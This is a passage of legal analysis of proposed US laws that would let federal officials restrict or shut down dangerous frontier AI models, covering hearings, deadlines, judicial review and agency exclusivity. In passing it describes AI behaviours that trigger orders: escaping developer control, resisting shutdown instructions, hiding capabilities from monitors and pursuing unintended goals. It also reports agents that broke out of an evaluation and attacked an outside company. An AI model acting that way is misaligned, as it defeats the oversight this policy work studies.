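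Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on a new model's capabilities and risks "before or when" deploying it, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Calder could therefore release the report and the weights at the same time. The Secretary could probably still stop a release beforehand, because an order may restrict deployment, but only if he learned of the danger in time. Warnings would come mainly from private auditors licensed by Commerce. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire one, and an auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary.

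### What the Secretary has to find

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

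The risk must also be imminent, but the bill defines that as "present or impending", which is easier to prove than the word "imminent" suggests. Under Anthropic's draft, a court might be unable to stop a model that could help a novice make a pathogen if nobody was yet known to be trying. Section 8 would let the Secretary argue that the risk of such an attack is already present, even if the attack is not imminent. Calder would reply that this reading makes the word "imminent" almost meaningless, since every dangerous model on sale poses a present risk. The Supreme Court sometimes uses the ordinary meaning of a defined term to narrow its definition. In Bond v. United States (2014), it refused to treat a woman who had spread irritant chemicals on her rival's door as a user of chemical weapons, although the definition was broad enough to cover her. Still, the Secretary has the better argument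 from the text, and Congress could settle the matter by stating that the attack itself need not be imminent.

Calder might also argue that its model offers nothing new, as Anthropic did in June. The definition excludes information that is publicly accessible in similar form, but only if it comes from a source other than a foundation model, the bill's term for a general-purpose AI model. Calder could therefore cite a textbook but not a rival's chatbot. It could still argue that help a weapon-maker can get from a chatbot on sale to everyone does not count as "not publicly available". The two clauses conflict, and a judge would have to decide which one controls.

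The bill counts reinforcement learning towards the 10^26 threshold, so it would clearly cover Calder's model of 1.1 x 10^26 operations. But the new Under Secretary for AI Security, who would run the programme, could raise the threshold but not lower it. If engineers learned to build an equally dangerous model with half the computing, section 8 would not apply to it until Congress lowered the threshold.

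An order can restrict a model without shutting it down. The Secretary could forbid Calder to publish the weights but let it keep serving customers, or suspend answers to biology questions until a particular filter was working. The Commerce Department had less precise tools in June, when it tried to restrict foreigners' access and Anthropic had to cut off everyone.

### From a provisional order to a final one

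The Secretary would first issue a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination that the risk exists. Before issuing it, he would normally have to notify Calder and give it a chance to fix the problem and to be heard. The bill does not specify how long Calder would have. If the risk was too imminent for notice, he could act immediately, but he would have to explain in writing why he could not wait and then promptly let Calder propose a fix.

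The exception could easily become the usual practice for published weights. Calder is under no standstill, so notice of a possible order would give it time to publish the weights lawfully. An order would then do little good, because it would not cover a person who downloaded the weights and runs them independently. It binds only Calder, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acts in concert with them, though it normally extends to modified versions of the model.

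A provisional order takes effect as soon as the Secretary serves it on the developer. Suppose he serves one on Calder on 1 March, and both sides use all the time the bill allows:

| Day | Date | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 March | The Secretary serves the order and it takes effect |
| 10 | 11 March | Last day for Calder to request a hearing |
| 40 | 10 April | Last day for the Secretary to hold the hearing and decide |
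| 45 | 15 April | The order lapses unless the Secretary has issued a final order |

Calder can shorten the provisional order by applying early, because the order lapses on day 45 or seven days after the hearing decision, whichever comes first. If Calder applied on day 2 and the Secretary took the full 30 days to decide, the decision would come on day 32 and the order would lapse on day 39. An application on day 8 or later would shorten the order only if the Secretary took less than 30 days.

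The deadlines put pressure on the Secretary. If Calder has requested a hearing, the Secretary must decide the case before issuing a final order, and must issue that order before the provisional one lapses. A decision on day 42 would probably still be valid, since courts seldom punish a short delay, but if he had not decided by day 45 he would lose the order. He could then issue a second provisional order only on materially different facts. EPA faces no comparable consequence when it misses a deadline on a chemical.

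A final order requires a full finding of imminent catastrophic risk, with the facts and main reasons in writing. The order lasts 90 days. The Secretary may renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each, but each renewal needs a new finding based on current facts. A final order issued on 14 April would run until 13 July, so Calder's model could be off the market for 134 days before the first renewal.

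The finding must include a technical assessment only "if the Secretary has published methods" that bear on it, and section 8 does not require him to publish any. A Secretary who wanted to avoid testing his claims would therefore have a reason not to publish them. Congress could remove that incentive by requiring him to publish methods within a fixed time and allowing final orders only if he had applied those methods.

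Every order must state the criteria for lifting it and, if a repair could solve the problem, specify the repair. The Secretary must rescind the order once Calder meets them or the imminent risk has passed. Calder may apply for rescission at any time and must get an answer within 14 days. After a refusal, the Secretary can summarily reject another application unless it relies substantially on new facts. These terms are much clearer than those Anthropic received in June, when members of Congress had to ask what would end the restriction.

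### The hearing inside Commerce

At the hearing, the Secretary has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill does not define the phrase. Federal contracting rules, which require adequate evidence to suspend a contractor, define it as enough information to support a reasonable belief, and a judge might well adopt that definition. The Secretary could then win even if Calder's evidence was somewhat more convincing than his.

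The Secretary also decides whether he has met his own burden, or appoints a hearing officer to conduct the hearing. The Supreme Court held in Withrow v. Larkin (1975) that due process allows one body to both investigate and judge a case, unless there are signs of actual bias. So the arrangement is probably lawful, but it makes putting the burden on the government less valuable. Congress could require an outside hearing officer who had no part in preparing the order.

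Calder would get more evidence than Ralls did. The Secretary must hand over any technical assessment and "all information" he relied on, with no exception for classified material. The drafters knew such material might matter, because they let him send Congress a classified annex. An administration would probably resist giving secret test results to engineers without clearances, and the bill does not explain how to resolve that conflict. A right to an unclassified summary, and to have cleared lawyers see the rest, would be easier to enforce than a right to all the information.

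### When a court may step in

Calder can't challenge a provisional order in the ordinary way. Subsection (k)(1) provides that such an order is not final agency action and that no court has jurisdiction over it until the Secretary issues a final order. After that, Calder may challenge both orders in the federal trial court in Washington. If the Secretary lets the provisional order lapse instead, ordinary review never becomes available, so he could keep a model off the market for 45 days without defending his reasons to a judge.

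There might be no public record either, because the Secretary has to publish final orders, renewals and rescissions, but not a provisional order that expires. Four congressional committees would receive a copy of the provisional order within three days of its issue. That is a useful check, but the committees could not restore the customers Calder had lost.

The government has a decent argument for the delay. A judge asked to rule on day 3 would have little evidence to consider, and the hearing might settle or narrow the dispute. In Thunder Basin Coal v. Reich (1994), the Supreme Court made a mining company take its objections through the agency's review process before going to court. But that company could eventually take its claims to an appeals court. Under section 8, Calder is assured of that only if the Secretary issues a final order.

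The rule against repeated provisional orders is hard to enforce for the same reason. Suppose the first order lapses on 15 April and the Secretary issues another on 16 April, relying on the same jailbreak described in different words. The second order breaks the Act, but it is also provisional. Calder's best statutory argument would rest on subsection (l)(3), which lets a developer sue over an action against its model "that is not taken in accordance with this section". The government would answer that (k)(1) deals specifically with provisional orders and allows only one exception, for certain constitutional claims. The government's reading is probably better, because otherwise a developer could challenge a provisional order in court by alleging any mistake, and (k)(1) would mean little.

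If Calder defied the order, it would face a civil penalty of up to $10 million for each day of each violation. The Attorney General would have to sue to collect it, which avoids much of the jury problem in Romney's bill. A judge who found that Calder had violated an order, or was about to, would have to order it to comply, and the government would not have to prove irreparable harm. Congress would thus have replaced the ordinary injunction test with the clarity *Starbucks* requires.

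A wilful violation could also bring a fine of up to $1 million and ten years in prison. In United States v. Mendoza-Lopez (1987), a case about immigrants prosecuted for returning after deportation, the Supreme Court held that the government may not rely on an administrative order to prove a crime if the defendant never had a meaningful chance to have a court review it. A manager prosecuted for ignoring a provisional order could make the same argument.

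If Calder sues over a final order, the court must set a schedule within 10 days and expedite the case, but it has no deadline for a ruling. The order stays in force meanwhile. Ordinarily, a judge can pause an agency's order if the challenger will probably win and would suffer irreparable harm. Under (k)(4), the judge may pause a final order only after determining that it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful, so Calder would almost have to win the case before getting temporary relief. The case could easily outlast the 90 days, though Calder could also challenge a renewal, which counts as a new final order.

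### A complaint about Calder's own hearing

Subsection (k)(7), the exception for constitutional claims, preserves jurisdiction over a claim that section 8 itself, or "the structure or authority of the Secretary under this Act", violates the Constitution. The exception resembles the Supreme Court's decision in Axon Enterprise v. FTC (2023), which let a maker of police equipment challenge the FTC's structure in court before the FTC had finished its case against the company. The Court reasoned that undergoing a hearing before an unconstitutional body is an injury that a later ruling cannot undo.

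Suppose Calder sues on day 20 of a provisional order. The exception plainly applies if Calder argues that Congress may not let an official shut down a product before any hearing, because that argument challenges the section. It also applies if Calder argues that the Secretary's role as both accuser and judge is unconstitutional.

But suppose Calder complains that the hearing officer refused to show it the test results that mattered. Section 8 required the Secretary to provide them, so Calder's complaint is that an official treated it unfairly while carrying out a valid law, which is essentially what Ralls argued. On a plain reading, (k)(7) does not cover that claim. Congress also seems to have excluded other constitutional claims by listing only some.

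A judge might let the claim proceed anyway, as the courts did in *Webster* and *Ralls*, because section 8 does not expressly rule out other constitutional claims. If the order is about to lapse, refusing to hear the claim now could mean that no court ever hears it. Calder could also try to present its complaint as a challenge to section 8 as applied to its own case. That would work better if the statute itself caused the unfairness, for example through a 30-day wait for a decision, than if an official had broken the statute's rules.

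Congress could avoid the argument by having (k)(7) also preserve a claim "that an action taken under this section violates the Constitution". The government might object that every developer would then call its complaint a constitutional one. But judges can dismiss weak claims quickly, and a developer with a strong claim needs a hearing while the order is still in force.

### Whether other agencies could still act

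Subsection (l) makes section 8 the exclusive means for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. No other statute may be read to authorize such a restriction unless it expressly refers to section 8. If an official acts without this authority, the action is unenforceable and the developer may sue.

Without such a clause, a Secretary could avoid the deadlines and hearings by sending an export-control letter instead. The clause would also have given Anthropic a much stronger lawsuit in June. The export statute blocks ordinary court review, and a company claiming that an official exceeded his powers has to identify a specific prohibition. Subsection (l) provides both the prohibition and a right to sue.

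It is less clear that the clause would have barred Commerce's June letter. Lutnick's stated reason was that the models might reach foreign military-intelligence users. The bill does not list espionage as a catastrophic risk, so on its face the letter would have fallen outside the clause. Anthropic could reply that the clause bars an action officials take even "in substantial part" because of imminent catastrophic risk. David Sacks had publicly said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable, and Commerce lifted the controls in return for promises about security risks and malicious use. When the Supreme Court rejected the first Trump administration's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census in 2019, it ruled that judges need not accept a reason the evidence shows to be contrived.

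Even so, Anthropic would have had to show that officials feared an incident that met the bill's threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or over $1 billion in damage. A desire to keep useful hacking tools from Russia would not have been enough. Based on the public evidence, the government would probably have won this point.

The clause therefore gives an official who wants to avoid section 8 a reason to understate the danger. If Commerce believes that a model could do $2 billion of damage next week, it has to follow section 8, with its hearing and 45-day limit. If it fears $300 million of damage, or a catastrophe several years away, the clause does not apply and Commerce can look for another statute with fewer safeguards.

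Congress could fix this by making section 8 the only way to stop a model's release or use inside the United States based on its capabilities. Export controls and sanctions would still apply to foreign recipients. A clause covering every national-security ground would be too broad, because it could stop the government from blocking a sale of model weights to a Chinese military laboratory.

The clause also restricts agencies that may know more than Commerce. If the NSA discovered that a model was about to disable a power grid, it would have to persuade the Secretary to act. Congress could reduce this drawback by requiring the Secretary to name a deputy who can sign an order at any hour. The clause does not apply to state officials. Section 9 separately bars states from imposing new duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, but it leaves generally applicable state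 laws in place, so a state attorney general could still use one to ask a court to stop a dangerous model.

### A Cabinet officer or an independent board

Section 8 leaves the decision to a Cabinet secretary, who must consult the Under Secretary for AI Security but may overrule her. The Secretary also appoints the Under Secretary, so the Senate would have no vote on the official who runs the programme. Critics of political control used to have an obvious alternative, which was for Congress to give the power to a board of experts who served fixed terms and whom the President could fire only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty.

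The Supreme Court largely closed off that option on 29 June 2026. President Trump had fired two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, including Rebecca Slaughter, although the statute allowed removal only for cause. In Trump v. Slaughter, the justices ruled six to three that this protection is unconstitutional. They overruled Humphrey's Executor v. United States, the 1935 decision that had upheld it, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains. According to Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency*, the ruling covers the heads of agencies that exercise executive power.

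On the same day, the Court upheld the independence of the Federal Reserve in Trump v. Cook, according to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026). Chief Justice Roberts also acknowledged that some offices Congress creates, such as the Federal Reserve and the federal courts, lack executive power, as Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reported. An AI board would struggle to join that list because it would order companies to stop selling products and have them fined if they refused, which is much closer to the FTC's work than to setting interest rates.

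Congress could still create a board whose members the President may fire at will. It would have some value, because a President who wanted to block a rival's model would have to persuade several people or dismiss them publicly. But it would also be slower, and it could not act at all without a quorum.

A Cabinet officer can act within hours, and voters know which President appointed him. The main danger is that he may use the power for reasons unrelated to safety. The Commerce Department promotes American industry as well as regulating it, and its Secretary's finances can raise doubts about his motives. Lau and colleagues report that House Democrats have opened an inquiry into whether Nvidia holdings associated with Secretary Lutnick's family influenced his decisions about chip exports. The inquiry doesn't prove that they did, but a developer that competes with a company the official favours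 would reasonably want someone else to review his decisions.

After *Slaughter*, judges are the only decision-makers the President clearly cannot fire. So the choice between a Secretary and a board matters less than whether a court must approve an order for it to continue. Congress could also make political interference easier to see by requiring the Secretary to publish the Under Secretary's technical advice whenever he rejects it.

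### The Kill Switch Act and the Department of Homeland Security

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the other House bill introduced on 23 July, would give a similar power to a different Cabinet officer, the Secretary of Homeland Security. Companies would have to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems, and the Secretary could order them to use it. The Secretary would act through the director of the department's cybersecurity agency, after consulting Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, sponsored the bill as H.R. 9917.

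The Secretary of Homeland Security must find that a "covered incident" has already occurred. An incident is covered if unintended conduct by the system kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in damage. It is also covered, even if no harm results, if the system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down, conceals its capabilities from a monitoring mechanism, or pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

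That last category is broad enough that it arguably covers an assistant that kept trying to book a flight after its user cancelled the request. The response must be proportionate, so the department could not reasonably shut down a whole model over one flight booking, but it would have a legal basis for some kind of order against almost any advanced system. The FRONTIER Act sets a much higher threshold of danger but does not require an incident first. If Calder's tests showed that its model could design a pathogen, Commerce could act the same day, while Homeland Security would have to wait for an incident.

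The Kill Switch Act might also miss new models. It covers a company only if the company made at least $500 million in the previous calendar year from the technology in question. If "technology" means a particular model, a model released in March 2027 would fall outside the Act that year because it earned nothing in 2026. The department could fix this by reading the word to include the whole product line, or by changing the definition, which it must update by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

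Broadband Breakfast asks whether the bill would apply to an incident like the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the sponsors introduced it. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing, and OpenAI's agents broke out during an internal evaluation. The government could answer that the agents had left the test by the time they attacked an outside company. But the bill covers technology that a company offers to others, and OpenAI had not released the model involved. Congress could remove both obstacles by covering internal use, as section 8 does, and by treating an escape from a test as an incident.

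Calder would have 48 hours to ask Homeland Security to reconsider an order. The department would have five days to respond, and silence would count as a refusal. The order would stay in force throughout. The bill does not require advance notice, written reasons for the company or a hearing, and it sets no end date for the order. Under *Ralls*, Calder could probably demand at least the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it.

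Calder could get to a judge sooner than under section 8, though. It could petition the federal appeals court in Washington immediately, or at any time within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no deadline for the court and no special standard of review, so the judges would presumably apply the ordinary APA test.

The penalty for defying an order is up to $20 million a day, twice the FRONTIER Act's maximum. But the department could assess it after its own hearing, so the penalty is open to the objection that succeeded in *Jarkesy*. The FRONTIER Act's penalty is easier to defend because a court imposes it.

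If Congress passed both bills unchanged, they could conflict. Suppose a model escaped its developer's control and threatened to disable hospitals. Homeland Security could call this a covered incident, but an order based on the danger to patients would also rest on an imminent catastrophic risk. Section 8 would make Commerce the only department allowed to act on that ground, and the Kill Switch Act does not refer to section 8. A later Congress can override an earlier one's exclusivity clause, but a judge would have to decide whether it had meant to. The drafters could resolve the conflict by adding a sentence to either bill.

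### The Senate draft

Three senators were negotiating a third bill: John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Their draft comes closest to giving the government power over release itself. It would let the government block certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relied on Reuters interviews with Senate aides and others involved in the talks.

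The draft would also impose a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. This is a standard of conduct, so by itself it would not require developers to delay a release. It could give a regulator or an injured person grounds to act against a careless developer, depending on who could enforce it.

By mid-September, the senators had not published a text and were still debating how much power the government should have and who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. Cruz said the project dealt with biological and nuclear threats, a narrower scope than that of either House bill. Without a text, the public cannot know whether the draft has a waiting period, what "unsafe" means or whether the court would owe the government any deference. Each of these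 details would affect Calder more than the general power to block.

### Supporters, critics and prospects

Obernolte said the FRONTIER Act would protect Americans from catastrophic risk and give developers clear rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and one of the bill's five original cosponsors, praised it for concentrating on a handful of companies. His description fits the auditing rules better than section 8, which covers any developer that has trained a frontier model, regardless of revenue. Trahan's office later quoted nine organizations praising the bill. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has also called for the government to have the power to halt models that pose catastrophic risks.

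One critic doubts that the government could use the power competently. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* argues that the bill does little to establish the Under Secretary's office, despite assigning it work that includes licensing auditors, reviewing incident reports and coverage thresholds, and advising on emergency orders. The June draft from which the bill grew would have provided $100 million a year for the federal agency overseeing the auditors, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. A short-staffed office would struggle to assemble a case in the 45 days before a provisional order lapses, so this criticism matters more for section 8 than it might seem.

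Another commentary, *Congress moves at tech pace*, correctly notes that developers would have to report a loss of control even if it caused no harm. It also says the government could act only on large events, which slightly overstates the limit. The Secretary has to find a risk of a large event, and a harmless escape might be good evidence of that risk.

Industry has been interested in the bill mainly because it would limit state law. Technology companies want a single national standard, and the FRONTIER Act as introduced came closer to that than any other House bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would let states keep stricter rules, but she had not released the text by the end of the month. According to Lau and colleagues, the new version would also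 expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. They also report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. None of the revisions concerns emergency orders.

The original bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action in September. The Kill Switch Act was still in the Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wants it passed before this Congress ends on 3 January, and his election as chair of the House Democratic caucus gives him more influence over the next Congress. He also opposes any federal AI law that would stop states from going further, so he could obstruct the original FRONTIER Act, whose rival he sponsors.

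The Senate draft loses some of its advantage in January, because Thune controls the Senate's schedule and Cruz the committee only while Republicans have the majority. The new Democratic majority may prefer a version with mandatory government testing, but President Trump could still veto it.

### Clauses that would make section 8 an objection window

Section 8 already has several things a window needs, including a named official, a defined danger and orders that expire. Congress could add the missing wait with a clause like this:

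"A frontier developer may not deploy a frontier model, or make a substantial modification to one, until 30 days after it files notice with the Secretary. Within that time, the Secretary may issue a provisional order if he determines that the release would present a catastrophic risk, whether or not the risk is imminent. If he issues no order in that time, the developer may release the model. The order lapses after 30 days unless the United States District Court for the District of Columbia finds that the release would present such a risk."

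If Calder filed on 1 March, it would hear from the Secretary by 31 March or be free to release the model. An order issued on 31 March would expire on 30 April unless the government had persuaded the judge. This timetable follows the one suggested by the film-censorship cases and would replace the 45-day and 90-day periods for models that Calder had not yet released.

The bill's existing definition of a substantial modification is useful here because it includes releasing the weights. If Calder had offered its model only through its own servers, it would have to file again before publishing the weights. A new feature can also count as a substantial modification if it makes a fresh risk assessment necessary. The Under Secretary would need to write narrow regulations on which features count, or developers would have to wait a month before releasing routine updates.

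Several existing provisions would have to change too. Subsection (e)(2) lets the Secretary skip notice in an emergency, but a standstill already bars the developer from releasing the model while it answers the evidence, so Congress could require notice and a chance to cure in every case involving an unreleased model. The bar on early court review in (k)(1) would need an exception, because the judge has to rule while the order is still provisional. The exclusivity clause would need to cover catastrophic risks that are not imminent. Otherwise, Commerce could use another statute to hold back a model after the window had closed.

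The $10 million daily fine applies only to violations of an emergency order, so a developer that ignored the standstill would not owe it. Congress should extend the fine to early release and let the Attorney General get an immediate injunction on the same terms. Section 8's present powers could remain for models already on sale, since a dangerous jailbreak may not be discovered until months after the window has closed.
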